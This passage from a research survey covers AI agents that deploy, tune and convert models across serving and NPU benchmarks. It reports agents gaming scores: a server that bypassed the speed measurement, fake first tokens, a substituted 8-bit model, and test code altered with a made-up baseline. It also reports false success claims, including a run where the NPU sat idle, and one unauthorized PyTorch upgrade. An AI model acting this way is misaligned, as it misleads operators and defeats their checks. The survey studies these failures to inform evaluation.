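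Most of the mistaken agents had tested something substantial. In only 16 of the 102 cases, the agent had run just a shallow check, such as importing a library or displaying a help message. In all 32 cases where one of the three strongest models stopped by choice and failed, the agent had run a meaningful check, but on the wrong target or with weaker requirements than the experiment's. Wang and colleagues call this "self-validation drift".

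The instructions probably contributed to the false reports. They called for "a simple smoke test" and told the agent not to run the paper's full experiments, although they also said that the user would run experiments on the machine later. The AdaLoRA agent roughly followed the first two instructions. Telling the agent to run a few steps of the paper's actual experiment might have produced fewer false reports, but the study didn't test this.

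The choice of scaffold may also have lowered the pass rates, since OpenHands did far worse than SWE-agent on M2ABench. The tested models date from the first part of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do considerably better.

### Choosing and tuning the serving software

An agent that can start a model still has to choose an inference engine and its settings. *InferenceBench* (Yeon, Rank and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave agents the language model Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, one H100 GPU and two hours to build the fastest server they could. Each run had one of four goals: a quick first token after a long prompt, fast generation of long answers, high throughput with up to 64 simultaneous requests, or a balance of all three.

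The score is the server's speed relative to a plain PyTorch server. The final server must reach at least 95% of the plain server's accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions, and an AI agent checks the run for cheating. A run that fails either check or leaves no working server scores 1×, the same as the plain server.

In April 2026, the researchers tested 15 combinations of model and settings. The models included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5. Each combination was tried three times on each goal, for 180 runs. Of these, 117 (65%) passed both checks, 34 failed or didn't complete the accuracy check, 18 left no usable server and 11 failed the check for cheating.

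Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best overall score of the 15 agents, at 8.08×. Seven of the agents beat vLLM with its default settings, which scored 4.05×. But ordinary search programs, which try different settings without using a language model, did better than every agent. The best of them reached 11.53× in two hours with vLLM, and one that picked settings at random reached 10.20×.

The search programs had one advantage in this comparison, because they started with an engine and a list of settings to vary, while the agents had to build everything themselves. The researchers therefore gave two agents a working vLLM server at the start. GPT-5.4 then passed both checks in all 12 runs, up from 10, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed in 11, up from 5. Both still scored below the best search program on every goal, so the time spent on setup explains only part of the gap.

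The agents also rarely considered a different engine. The final server used vLLM in 169 of the 180 runs, although the search programs found that the best engine depended on the goal:

| Goal | Best agent | Best search with vLLM | Best search with SGLang | Best search with TGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick first token | 3.69× | 4.48× | **5.06×** | 3.98× |
| Fast long answers | 12.03× | **15.23×** | 11.91× | 4.31× |
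| Many simultaneous requests | 33.93× | 46.70× | 33.05× | **89.00×** |
| Balance of all three | 3.66× | 5.69× | 4.84× | **6.10×** |

TGI, the older engine that couldn't load Qwen3 in the Hugging Face example, was by far the fastest for Mistral under heavy load. An agent that had learned to avoid TGI after the Qwen3 failure would have chosen the wrong engine here. However, the search programs had two hours for each engine, so trying all three took six hours.

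Under heavy load, vLLM's default settings scored 48.69×, higher than any agent's average and slightly higher than the best search with vLLM. Most of the remaining improvement came from changing the engine.

The agents seemed to know the relevant techniques. Quantization came up in 96% of the transcripts, and a method of processing long prompts in pieces came up in 97%. But in a typical run, the agent tried only one set of non-default settings in two hours. Agents usually got vLLM working, then spent the rest of the time measuring or repairing the same server.

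Some agents found a good configuration but did not keep it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3.89×, but would have scored 7.77× if each run had been scored on its best valid server. Longer runs didn't solve this problem. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 3.37× with two hours and 3.24× with eight, partly because more of the longer runs ended with an invalid server.

Better instructions helped Claude Opus 4.7 much more than GPT-5.4. The researchers told agents to measure a baseline, change one thing at a time, record each result and keep the last 15 minutes for validation. With these instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a valid server in 11 of 12 runs instead of 5, and its score rose from 2.25× to 8.61×. GPT-5.4, which was already more reliable, improved only from 5.08× to 5.51×. Models that look weak at deployment may therefore fail mainly because they don't keep a working version to return to.

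### Servers that gamed the score

In one run, GPT-5.3-Codex submitted a server with a measured speed of 118 million tokens per second and a measured delay of 6.4 nanoseconds per token. The speed limit from the previous section rules this out, because an H100 needs more than 2 milliseconds to read a 7-billion-parameter model once, even with the weights stored at one byte each. That is about 350,000 times the measured delay. The server had bypassed the measurement, but it still passed the accuracy check with 122 correct answers out of 500, just above the required 121.6.

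In two other runs, the agents used a subtler trick. The goal was a quick first token, so they made the server send a single space as soon as a request arrived and only then start processing the prompt. The measured delay fell below 3 milliseconds, and the output passed the accuracy check because the rest of the answer was genuine. Users of such a server would wait as long as before, while its monitoring showed an almost instant response. In one of the two runs, GPT-5.2 left a code comment naming the trick.

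Cheating became much more common with a shorter prompt. The researchers removed the list of suggested optimizations and told agents only that they had full access to the machine and the internet. The judge then flagged 6 of 12 runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and 2 of 12 by GPT-5.4. In many of these runs, the agent had downloaded an 8-bit copy of the model that Red Hat had published and served it under the original Mistral name.

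That case is less clear-cut than a fake first token. The prompt allowed quantization and explicitly ruled out only other architectures and smaller "pre-distilled" models, so an agent might have thought the 8-bit copy was acceptable. In a real deployment, however, users would unknowingly rely on a file from a different publisher. Two of the Opus runs are harder to excuse, because the agent altered the test program. In one, the agent relaxed a check on input length and supplied a made-up accuracy baseline near zero. These changes didn't affect the final scores, because the researchers ran their own copy of the test outside the agent's environment.

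The number of flagged runs depends on the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. This was an awkward choice because the same model ranked first, although a second judge, GPT-5.4, mostly agreed with it. The researchers also checked 50 runs by hand and found one violation that Claude had missed and no runs that it had wrongly flagged.

### Newer models with more realistic traffic

*ServerBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent had eight hours and no internet access to turn a minimal server into a complete serving system. The agent also had to decide how many user sessions to serve at once.

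The traffic came from recorded sessions of coding agents. The researchers replaced the private text but kept the requests' lengths, shared context and dependencies on one another, so a slow answer delayed the next request, as it would in real use.

The score compares the value of what the server produces with the cost of its GPUs:

D = Σ qᵢvᵢ ÷ (d × r × W / 3600)

Here vᵢ is the value of the tokens in request i at fixed prices, and qᵢ is 1 if the request meets the latency targets for both the first token and the later ones, and 0 otherwise. The server uses d GPUs, each of which costs r per hour, and the measurement lasts W seconds. A server that produces $3.65 of tokens on time while using $0.83 of GPU time scores 4.40. Serving more sessions raises the score only if the answers still arrive on time.

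Eleven models attempted three deployments, one on a single L40 GPU and two on a pair of them. In the table, a dash marks a submission that failed verification. GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed on all three deployments, so the table omits them:

| Model used by the agent | Gemma E4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Best standard engine, for comparison* | *0.61* | *1.62* | *1.47* |
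| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.47 | 4.40 | 2.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.97 | 4.34 | 2.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.75 | 3.18 | 1.48 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.59 | 2.84 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.15 | 1.16 | 0.62 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.55 | 1.11 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.52 | 0.93 | – |
| Qwen3.8-Max-0902 | 0.87 | – | – |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.22 | – | – |

Of the 33 entries, 22 passed verification and 13 beat the best standard engine. Only Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra beat that engine on all three deployments, and Astra beat it by less than 1% on the largest model.

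The best scores are impressive, but they don't show whether newer agents now outperform ordinary search. The researchers ran the standard engine, SGLang, with its recommended settings for each model, and chose how many sessions each engine should serve. They didn't run an automatic search over the other settings, and that kind of search beat the agents on InferenceBench.

Scores could also fall sharply between development and the final test. In one run on the 27-billion-parameter model, Opus 5.5 raised the number of sessions from 10 to 16 and revised the scheduling, and its score rose from 2.20 to 2.99. It detected that the server was overloaded but kept the configuration because the total value was higher despite the delays. In the final test, which used different sessions, the share of token value that arrived on time fell from 76.0% to 16.8%, and the score fell to 0.48.

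The development test happened to start with unusually light traffic. Zhong and colleagues later checked 128 other samples of sessions in less than eight seconds on a CPU. The development sample was near the 4th percentile for the number of request streams ready at the start, and the final sample was near the median. The agent could have found this out before relying on the result.

The table above omits the score of 0.48 because the researchers report only the best verified submission for each pair of agent and deployment. Opus 5.5's listed score of 2.64 comes from a different submission, which served eight sessions. The researchers allowed at most one rerun, and only after a clearly abnormal failure, but someone who deployed the model once could have ended up with the server that scored 0.48.

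Some failures affected only certain requests. Qwen3.8-Max-0902 wrote a rule for admitting new requests that left prompts in one range of lengths waiting forever, even when the server was otherwise idle. The agent successfully tested a short prompt and a replay that completed 11 requests, but the final test stalled on a 315,000-token input. Kimi K3's server could store a shared piece of context once but crashed when the same piece arrived again. After seeing errors, the agent had repaired a different fault and retested with a single long prompt on a fresh server, a test that couldn't trigger the crash.

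Opus 5.5 was more careful on the Gemma deployment. It had added a way to pause requests and restore them later, and to test this, it reduced the cache to force requests to pause. The test exposed invalid outputs from uninitialized memory, a fault that predated the new feature. The agent fixed the fault and compared resumed answers with answers from requests run alone. The server passed all three of the researchers' stress tests with the fix and failed all three when they later removed it.

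Only 5 of the 33 entries had a recorded check that the submitted server stopped generating at the right point under load or with long inputs. In 8 of the 11 entries that didn't pass, a related symptom appeared before the agent submitted its server.

ServerBench's question test is coarse. It uses 20 questions, and a server passes if it gets at most two fewer right than a plain version of the same model. If the plain version gets 16 right, a faulty server whose chance of a correct answer has fallen from 80% to 70% would still pass about 61% of the time. If the chance had fallen to 60%, it would pass about a quarter of the time. Other checks compare samples of the generated text with the original model's probabilities and might catch some of these faults.

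A review agent and human reviewers also inspect the code and the tested agent's recorded actions for forbidden shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues don't report how many submissions this review rejected, so ServerBench can't show whether newer models cheat more or less often than those tested on InferenceBench.

### Giving the accuracy check to a separate agent

*VibeServe* (Kamahori, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several agents. One plans the next improvement, another writes the code, a third judges whether the answers are still correct, and a fourth measures speed. The judge starts without the coding agent's earlier conversation, runs an accuracy test supplied by the user, and looks for shortcuts such as stored answers to known prompts. The coding agent can't edit the test or the reference model. The fourth agent measures speed only after the judge approves the code.

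With this arrangement, the agents built a server for Llama-3.1-8B that roughly matched vLLM after 60 rounds and 25 hours. The run would have cost about $744 at standard prices, mostly for the agents' tokens. The judge ran 90 times and the speed evaluator 60 times, which suggests the judge sent the work back about 30 times.

The agents' results were better where standard engines fit poorly. SGLang didn't run a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on four AMD accelerators until the agents modified it. The agents' own server produced 2,242 tokens per second within the response-time limits, 2.33 times the 961 that the modified and tuned SGLang produced. Part of this lead came from spending more time on their own server. When the agents spent the same 105 hours improving SGLang, it reached 1,637 tokens per second, which reduced the ratio to 1.37.

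Kamahori and colleagues also tried the Llama task with a single agent, using GPT-5.5 at medium effort. The agent repeatedly skipped its own accuracy and speed checks. After 35 hours, its server produced 617 tokens per second, compared with about 10,000 for the full system.

This supports keeping the accuracy check away from the agent that writes the code, but the test changed several things at once. The single agent had no separate judge or speed evaluator, and it didn't get the fresh start that each role gets. Another version kept the separate roles but had no library of written advice on serving systems, and it reached only 1,100 tokens per second, so the single agent's low speed can't be attributed to the missing judge alone. The skipped checks matter more for safety, because nothing else would have stopped a fast server that gave wrong answers.

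A separate judge also depends on the quality of the test the user supplies. For the large Qwen model, the test required at least 1,074 of 1,088 predicted tokens and all five complete answers to match the reference. For an image generator on a MacBook, the test allowed small visual differences. The agents took advantage of this by reusing an old intermediate result in 15 of every 16 steps, which helped make the generator 6.27 times as fast. A user who needed exact images would have had to supply a stricter test.

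### What a pass says about safety

A pass on ServerBench is useful evidence that a server is reliable, because the server has handled half an hour of unfamiliar sessions and its answers have stayed reasonably close to those of the original model. A pass on M2ABench is much weaker evidence, because a server that gives wrong answers can pass. Both results apply only to the server that the researchers tested, so an agent's high pass rate doesn't show that its next deployment works.

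None of these scoring rules covers who can reach the endpoint, how much access the service's account has or whether stored passwords are exposed, so an agent could leave a server open to the internet without losing points. They also don't measure whether another person could follow the agent's instructions. DeployBench collects a runbook from every run, but the pass or fail result depends only on the state of the machine.

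The benchmarks also provide little evidence about whether an agent would ask before doing something risky. DeployBench gives agents administrator rights on a disposable machine. InferenceBench runs Claude Code with all permission requests turned off, inside a container with full access and an internet connection. These settings are sensible for an unattended experiment, but they mean that an agent never has to decide whether to ask. With the same settings on a company's cloud account, the agent could delete or expose things that don't exist in the test environment.

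Operators can still borrow much from how the researchers ran their tests. The researchers decided what would count as success and kept the final check where the agent couldn't change it. ServerBench also rebuilds the submitted server from scratch before testing it. Without an independent check, the operator of an ordinary deployment has only the agent's own report, and on DeployBench at least 45% of the reports of success were false. Writing these checks takes work, though: Wang and colleagues had to build one by hand for each of their 51 tasks, and they give this as the reason the benchmark is so small.

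## Case studies of agents converting models for new hardware

The serving-speed benchmarks in the previous section used GPUs that can run PyTorch, the software in which researchers train most models. Many phones, laptops and small computers also contain a neural processing unit (NPU), a low-power processor built for neural-network calculations. An NPU usually can't run a PyTorch model directly, so someone has to convert the model first. Several research groups have studied how agents do this conversion. Their case studies cover few models but include details of individual mistakes that a pass rate leaves out.

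### From PyTorch to a compiled file

The agent first runs the original model on a few fixed inputs and saves the outputs. It then exports the model to ONNX, a file format that many inference engines can read. A PyTorch model is a Python program, whereas an ONNX file is a graph of mathematical operations and the connections between them. To check whether the export changed anything, the agent runs the ONNX version on the same inputs and compares its outputs with the saved ones. Mukherjee and Cha (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Optimization of Transformer-Based Neural Networks for Real-Time Inference*, accept an export if no output number differs from the original by more than 0.0001. For the two language models they tested, BERT and GPT-2, the differences stayed below 0.000006.

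The device's own converter may then reject some operators, and the agent has to replace them with equivalent ones. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AIPC*, a report by Qualcomm engineers, give the example of Mod, which returns the remainder of a division:

a mod b = a − b × ⌊a / b⌋

For 17 and 5, this gives 17 − 5 × 3 = 2. Qualcomm's converter rejected the rounding-down step as well, so the agents could use only division, multiplication and subtraction. This works only if the division drops the remainder, as integer division does. With ordinary division, the model would still convert, but the formula would give 0 for every pair of numbers, as in 17 − 5 × 3.4 = 0. One agent deployed the model containing this operator in 12 minutes without help. Another took 120 minutes and needed a person to guide the repair.

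Many NPUs also require fixed input sizes, while research models often accept images or text of any size. The agent therefore picks a size during conversion. In the Qualcomm tests, an image-enlarging model exported for the wrong size sometimes still ran but produced obviously wrong pictures. Models that generate output piece by piece are harder to convert to a fixed input size because their input grows at every step. In the speech recognizer Whisper, the part that writes the text, which is separate from the part that processes the audio, often ended up on the CPU.

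After compiling the model for the device, the agent again compares the compiled model's outputs with the reference outputs. The choice of test inputs matters. When Mukherjee and Cha ran a model entirely in 16-bit precision, text from Wikipedia produced invalid results six times as often as random inputs did.

### Two ways to order the same image

Converters can also change the order in which a model takes its input values. The two common layouts are NCHW and NHWC, where N is the number of images, C the color channels, H the height and W the width. PyTorch normally uses NCHW, which stores all of an image's red values first, then all the green and all the blue. NHWC stores the three color values of each pixel together.

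An example image has two pixels, the first with red, green and blue values of 1, 2 and 3, and the second with values of 4, 5 and 6.

| Layout | Order in memory |
|---|---|
| NCHW | 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6 |
| NHWC | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

A program that expects NHWC but receives the first row reads the pixels as (1, 4, 2) and (5, 3, 6). Both rows contain six valid numbers, so the program doesn't crash. Checking the array's dimensions would catch the mistake, unless the agent has already suppressed a dimension error by relabeling the array without reordering its contents.

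### Why a compiled TensorRT file stays with its chip

TensorRT has several small programs for each of many operations. During compilation, it looks for the fastest one on the GPU it is using. This took between 142 and 213 seconds for Mukherjee and Cha's models. The compiled file contains machine code selected for that GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Engine Compatibility*, it works by default only on the same type of GPU, with the same version of TensorRT, and on the same operating system and processor family.

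TensorRT reports most mismatches. It will not load a file if its own version or the GPU's generation differs from what the file requires. For smaller differences, such as the number of processing units on the chip, it only issues a warning, and the model may run more slowly. An agent can build a more portable file, but TensorRT then leaves out the chip-specific programs, which can also slow the model. Downloading a file that someone else has compiled is also risky because it contains executable code, and NVIDIA warns against loading one from an untrusted source.

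### Quantization and calibration

Quantization to 8 bits replaces each number with one of 256 evenly spaced levels. In its simplest form, for values between 0 and some maximum, the step between levels is:

s = maximum / 255

The converted model stores a value x as the whole number nearest to x/s, where s is the step size. If the maximum is 5.1, the step size is 0.02, and 1.234 becomes 62, which stands for 1.24. A value of 8 exceeds the maximum, so the model clips it to 5.1.

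The converter can read the range of the weights from the model file. The range of the intermediate results depends on the input, so the agent has to run sample inputs, called calibration data, and record those results. If the samples are unlike real inputs, or the agent prepares them differently from real inputs, the range will be wrong. A single extreme value can also reduce precision. If one sample pushes the maximum to 51, the step between stored values grows to 0.2, so 1.234 rounds to 1.2 and everything below 0.1 rounds to 0.

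Wu, Su and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on YOLO-World, a model that finds objects in pictures from a written description. Their paper, *AIPC*, is an October follow-up to the Qualcomm report with the same short title. Accuracy rose by 8.4 percentage points when they switched from a method that uses the full range of values to one that can cut off rare extremes.

The converter's default settings did much worse. The converted model processed 3,600 images without an error but detected no objects, probably because its box coordinates and confidence scores shared one output. If coordinates run up to 640 pixels, the formula gives a quantization step of about 2.5, so every score between 0 and 1 rounds to 0. Separating the two outputs brought accuracy back to 74.6% of the original, and further changes raised it to about 96%.

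### Two vision models and four inference engines

The Qualcomm engineers are developing a method also called AIPC. It gives an agent written guidance (commands, lists of supported operators, known errors and their fixes) and a check after each stage. In *From PyTorch to the NPU*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried it on four inference engines, with YOLO-World and the image-enlarging model Real-ESRGAN. Other agents did the conversions without the guidance. The tests used 16-bit numbers and no quantization.

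| Engine and hardware | Real-ESRGAN, with guidance | Real-ESRGAN, without | YOLO-World, with guidance | YOLO-World, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVINO, Intel NPU | 18 min | 19 min | 12 min | 20 min |
| RKNN, Rockchip NPU | 16 min | Not completed | 25 min | Not tried |
| TensorRT, NVIDIA GPU | 21 min | 20 min | 17 min | 18 min |
| ONNX Runtime, Qualcomm NPU | 26 min | 20 min | Partial pass | Failed |

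In the published summary, agents completed 8 of 8 attempts with guidance and 3 of 5 without. But the second count appears to cover only Real-ESRGAN, and it includes an attempt with Qualcomm's own engine, which the guided agents weren't tested on. With YOLO-World included, the unguided agents completed 5 of 8. Of the seven combinations both groups tried, the guided agents completed all seven, counting the partial pass, and the unguided agents completed five. If guidance made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance 46% of the time. The researchers call the results preliminary and not statistically significant.

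The unguided agent's Rockchip conversion failed because the agent didn't know that the chip uses the NHWC data layout (batch, height, width, channels). It spent about 90 minutes rewriting operators and adjusting quantization settings, but its outputs still didn't match PyTorch's. Once a person mentioned the layout, the conversion could succeed. The guided agents had a tool that reordered the data automatically. Both groups did about equally well with OpenVINO and TensorRT, so written guidance probably helps most with facts that are hard to discover by trial and error.

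Guidance didn't keep the agents to the plan, however. While converting YOLO-World for the Rockchip NPU, a guided agent upgraded PyTorch without authorization. The researchers had set their main agent not to interrupt the user with questions, which may be why it didn't ask first. Yet in the same run it did stop to ask after the model passed in a simulator on an ordinary CPU, and it treated the job as finished until a person told it to continue to the real device.

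Another guided agent, using TensorRT, skipped the layout step in its instructions. It also wrongly concluded that the GPU didn't support 16-bit numbers and switched to 32-bit, then checked again and switched back. The final model passed, so neither mistake shows in the result.

Without guidance, an agent chose a deprecated 1.x version of the package that connects ONNX Runtime to Qualcomm's NPU. The Real-ESRGAN model ran, and the researchers counted it as a pass, but the setup failed when they later changed to version 2.x. In an OpenVINO test, an agent made its own test images instead of using the ones supplied. When someone asked it to use the supplied images, the results showed that the conversion was correct, which the agent's first test hadn't established.

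### The idle processor

The failed YOLO-World run on Qualcomm hardware is the clearest case of a mistaken success report. The agent had no written guidance, but the researchers told it which Python environment to use and asked it to run the model from a file precompiled for the NPU. The agent tried, failed and stopped. The user then told it to continue without the compiled file. The model produced output, and the agent reported a successful deployment.

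The researchers checked a hardware monitor and found that the NPU had been inactive the whole time. They told the agent, which found the cause and got the model running on the NPU. The run took about an hour. The researchers marked it as not passed despite the repair and gave no reason. Later, they opened a new conversation with a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and let it read the files from the first attempt. It produced the compiled file that the first agent had failed to make.

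Su and colleagues don't say what the original fault was. If the NPU can't run an operator, ONNX Runtime normally runs it on the CPU instead, so part or all of a model can end up there without an error message. Comparing outputs wouldn't reveal this, because the CPU does the same calculation, often more precisely. The user would notice only a slower program or shorter battery life. As in many of the false reports on DeployBench, the agent had evidence that something worked, but not that it had done what was required.

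The scoring of this case was also a little uneven. A guided agent with the same model and hardware failed to produce a compiled file in one of its two tests and skipped that step as well. Its guidance included a procedure for the problem, but the agent didn't use it. The researchers marked that result "partially passed, acceptable".

One run is enough to show that an agent can report success while the processor it was supposed to use is idle, and what exposed the error. How often this happens is still unknown, because the researchers chose the models and hardware and may have looked more closely at runs that seemed odd. A count of such cases would be useful only if someone had monitored the processor in every run of a representative set.

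It happened again in later tests. Wu and colleagues had an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough for an organization to host itself, attempt 16 conversions. In one unguided run, which took 14.6 minutes, the agent moved YOLO-World to the GPU. In one guided run, which took 10 minutes, it put the whole text-generating part of Whisper on the CPU. Each was the fastest of three runs on its task, so a quick finish can be a reason for suspicion.

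### More runs, with stricter requirements

The October follow-up also tested seven models on a Qualcomm board, using more recent agents. In its published table, 12 of 17 guided runs met all requirements, compared with 3 of 18 unguided runs. The difference is much larger than before, but part of it reflects what the agents knew about the requirements. For example, all three unguided Whisper runs fell short because the agent left out the KV cache. Guided agents can be told to include one, whereas unguided agents had to infer this from the project. Clearer instructions might have closed some of the gap without any expert knowledge about the hardware.

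Guidance had its clearest effect in a second experiment, in which agents had to make a quantized version of Whisper that was both accurate and fast. Six of the seven guided runs met every target, compared with none of the six unguided runs (p = 0.0047). Most of this difference came from one setting for the number ranges, which on its own closed 91% of the speed gap between a default conversion and an expert one. All seven guided agents used the setting because the guidance recommended it, and none of the unguided agents found it.

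On YOLO-World, three of four guided runs reached the overall accuracy target, compared with one of four unguided runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). After the researchers added requirements such as not losing any whole class of objects, one run in each group passed. They conclude that agents use a correct recipe when someone writes it down. The experiment doesn't show whether AIPC's stages and checks help without the recipe, because no group of agents had only the stages and checks. Outsiders can't fully repeat the experiment because Qualcomm keeps the optimization part of AIPC private.

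The agents were more candid here than in the idle-processor case. In 5 of the 14 guided runs, the agent delivered a model that hadn't passed its final audit, and each time it said so in its report. An automatic release process that checked only for a finished file would still have released the model, so Wu and colleagues recommend checks that can halt the process.

In *From Human Guidance to Autonomy*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such checks into an agent that converts language models for an AMD NPU. They first worked with Claude Code on one model and recorded every bug and repair, then turned the notes into skills. After each stage, the agent compares the NPU's results with a 32-bit calculation on a CPU and can't continue if the error is too large. At the end, a second agent with no memory of the work repeats every check and measures the speed again. Measuring speed can reveal that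 the NPU is idle even when the outputs are correct.

The agent deployed eight more models in half an hour to four hours each, and all passed their checks, including a manual one. Some used the NPU poorly, with one reaching only 24% of the first model's efficiency when processing prompts. All eight were text generators of broadly similar design. The process still pauses for human approval after each stage, and a person chose between possible repairs when the agent met an unknown bug. The study did not compare results with and without the second agent, so that agent's contribution is unclear.

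### AgentDP and the comparison with people

*AgentDP* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the first of these studies to time people doing the same job as the agents. Its system has four agents, all running on GPT-4o. The first turns the user's wishes into measurable targets. The second shrinks the model by trying different settings for quantization and pruning (removing less important weights). The third converts the model and tests it on the device, and the fourth stores settings that worked for reuse on similar models.

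The third agent can combine several inference engines. It lists the operators each engine supports and assigns each operator to the fastest suitable engine, unless switching engines would take more time than it saves. Only operators that no engine supports run on the CPU. Without this method, a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, ran on the CPU at 4.7 tokens per second instead of 15.6. The user had asked for at least 12, so in this case checking against a speed target would have revealed the problem.

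The researchers divided 15 developers into three groups of five: experts, people who knew AI models but not small devices, and people with little experience of either. The three tasks were recognizing images on a Raspberry Pi, recognizing emotion in speech on a Jetson Nano, and running a vision-language model on a mini PC.

| Task | AgentDP | People |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 3.3 hours | Experts: about 6 hours on tuning alone |
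| Emotion in speech | 17 hours | Middle group: about 60 hours; least experienced: about 80 |
| Vision-language model | Up to 80% less time than people | Both less experienced groups: more than 4 days |

The paper gives two headline figures for the time saved. The abstract's "up to 80%" comes from the vision-language task and compares AgentDP with unspecified "human baselines". These probably aren't the experts, since this is the largest saving and the less experienced groups were slow. The introduction gives up to 61% against experts, but the written results don't identify the task. *Automating Model Deployment on Mobile Devices*, a June 2026 workshop version of the study, repeats both figures and doesn't explain the 61% either. The hours given for image recognition imply a saving of at least 45% against experts, and more if the experts' other work took long.

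For someone deciding whether to replace an expert, 61% is therefore the relevant figure, though it is hard to verify. The hours reported are also elapsed time rather than working time. An agent can search for settings all night, and the paper doesn't say whether the developers' totals include nights and breaks. With five people per group, one slow participant could change a group's average considerably.

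AgentDP's image-recognition model was on average more than 13.8% more accurate than the alternatives and used 14.5% less memory. In the speech task, only AgentDP met every target. The experts' version took up more storage and processed about half as many recordings per second. On the vision-language task, the experts were slightly more accurate because they downloaded extra data and trained the compressed model further. AgentDP did neither, and it had little reason to, because the targets required only 15% correct answers in science and in technology.

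## Tests of what conversion changes in a model

The agents in these case studies compared a converted model's outputs with the original's. The changes an agent can find this way depend on how it measures closeness and which inputs it tries.

### A perfect similarity score and a different decision

A common measure is cosine similarity, which treats two lists of numbers as arrows and measures the angle between them. A result of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, whatever their lengths.

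Suppose a bank's fraud detector gives a payment a score of 2 for "fraud" and 1 for "legitimate", and the converted version gives it 4 and 2. The cosine similarity is:

(2 × 4 + 1 × 2) / (√5 × √20) = 10 / 10 = 1

The model turns its scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to each score and dividing each result by their total. The original puts the probability of fraud at 73% and the converted model puts it at 88%, so if the bank blocks payments above 80%, the converted model blocks one that the original would have allowed. A check of the top answer would also miss this, because both versions rank fraud first. Mukherjee and Cha's export test would catch it, because it measures the largest difference between matching numbers, which here is 2.

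Cosine similarity can also stay close to 1 when the top answer changes. If the original model scores two answers 10 and 9.9, and the converted model scores them 9.9 and 10, the similarity is 0.99995.

Even a strict measure misses errors if the test inputs are too much like the calibration data. Suppose an 8-bit model's calibration images all show daytime traffic, and one intermediate value never exceeds 5.1. With 256 levels, the rounding error on similar images is at most 0.01, so the converted model closely matches the original. At night, headlights push the same value to 6 in one image and 9 in another. The converted model clips both to 5.1, so its later layers receive the same number for two different scenes, an error that tests on daytime images would not reveal.

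### Defects in converters

Converters also contain ordinary bugs. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) analyzes 200 resolved bug reports, half about PyTorch's ONNX converter and half about TensorFlow's. In 56% of the reports the conversion crashed, and in 33% it produced a model that behaved wrongly.

They then converted real and synthetic models themselves and compared the outputs. The real models came from Hugging Face, and a program generated the synthetic ones by combining operations at random.

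| Outcome | Real models | Synthetic models |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 3,522 | 3,544 |
| Failed in Hugging Face's own export code | 798 | – |
| Crashed in the converter | 85 | 802 |
| Converted, but would not load | 46 | 1,498 |
| Ran, with different outputs | 20 | 320 |
| Ran, with matching outputs | 2,573 | 924 |

In published tests, about 1% of real models and 9% of synthetic ones silently gave different outputs after conversion. The rate for synthetic models is low partly because it includes the majority that never ran. Of the 1,244 that did run, 26% gave different outputs.

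Some of these differences may be harmless. Jajal and colleagues counted any gap above 10⁻⁷, but 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 1 are about that far apart, so a single rounding step can exceed the limit. They found no agreed standard for this limit, and another testing tool they mention allows gaps up to 10⁻³, which is 10,000 times larger.

Of the 320 mismatched synthetic models, 312 contained a sequence of operations that never appeared in a correctly converted one. The converters' test suites included few of the sequences that the mismatched models shared. An agent can therefore expect fewer mismatches when it converts a popular model than when it converts an unusual research design. The data are from 2023, and developers have since changed both converters.

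Bugs can also enter after the export. The ONNX Optimizer rewrites a model's graph to make it faster, for instance by merging neighboring operations. It doesn't change numerical precision, so the outputs should stay the same. In *OODTE*, Louloudakis and Rajan (2025) ran 130 models from the official ONNX collection before and after optimization. With default settings, the optimizer crashed or produced an invalid model for 12 of them (9.2%). For another 34 (26%), the outputs differed but no error was raised, although the difference was negligible for the one text generator among them.

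The top answer never changed in these tests, so checking only the top answers would have missed every difference. For one version of the image classifier ResNet-50, the top-ten answers differed by 13%. The object detector YOLOv3 still named the right objects, but its boxes overlapped the original model's by only 85% on average, which could matter to a robot arm reaching for an object. Most of the affected classifiers were older files that the optimizer had silently upgraded to a newer version of the format. Louloudakis and Rajan reported 15 bugs to the developers, 14 of them previously unknown.

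Newer results are better for conversions that keep full precision. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) tested four image classifiers and a model that judges the sentiment of sentences, using ONNX Runtime, TensorRT, and two converters that target phones, ExecuTorch and LiteRT. All 34 conversions that strictly kept 32-bit numbers gave the same top answer as the original model on every one of the 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences. TensorRT's default build, which allows faster, less precise arithmetic, changed at most 9 of the 7,854 image answers. True 16-bit builds changed at most 0.33% of answers.

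Rane also ran into five converter defects. Two of them let the export finish and caused an error only when the inference engine loaded the file, so an agent that stopped after exporting would have reported success.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

Quantizing the same image classifiers to 8 bits changed far more. Each cell below gives the share of top answers that changed, then the change in accuracy in percentage points. A dash marks a version that failed to build or load.

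| Converter | MobileNetV3 | EfficientNet B0 | ResNet-50 | DeiT tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONNX Runtime | 26.5% (−13.8) | 72.9% (−59.7) | 4.1% (−0.2) | 9.7% (−0.8) |
| TensorRT | 73.1% (−55.4) | 98.1% (−84.3) | 8.1% (−1.9) | – |
| ExecuTorch | 10.2% (−2.6) | 17.0% (−9.3) | 2.5% (−0.5) | – |
| LiteRT | 10.7% (−2.8) | 17.4% (−9.6) | 2.4% (−0.4) | 3.7% (−0.1) |

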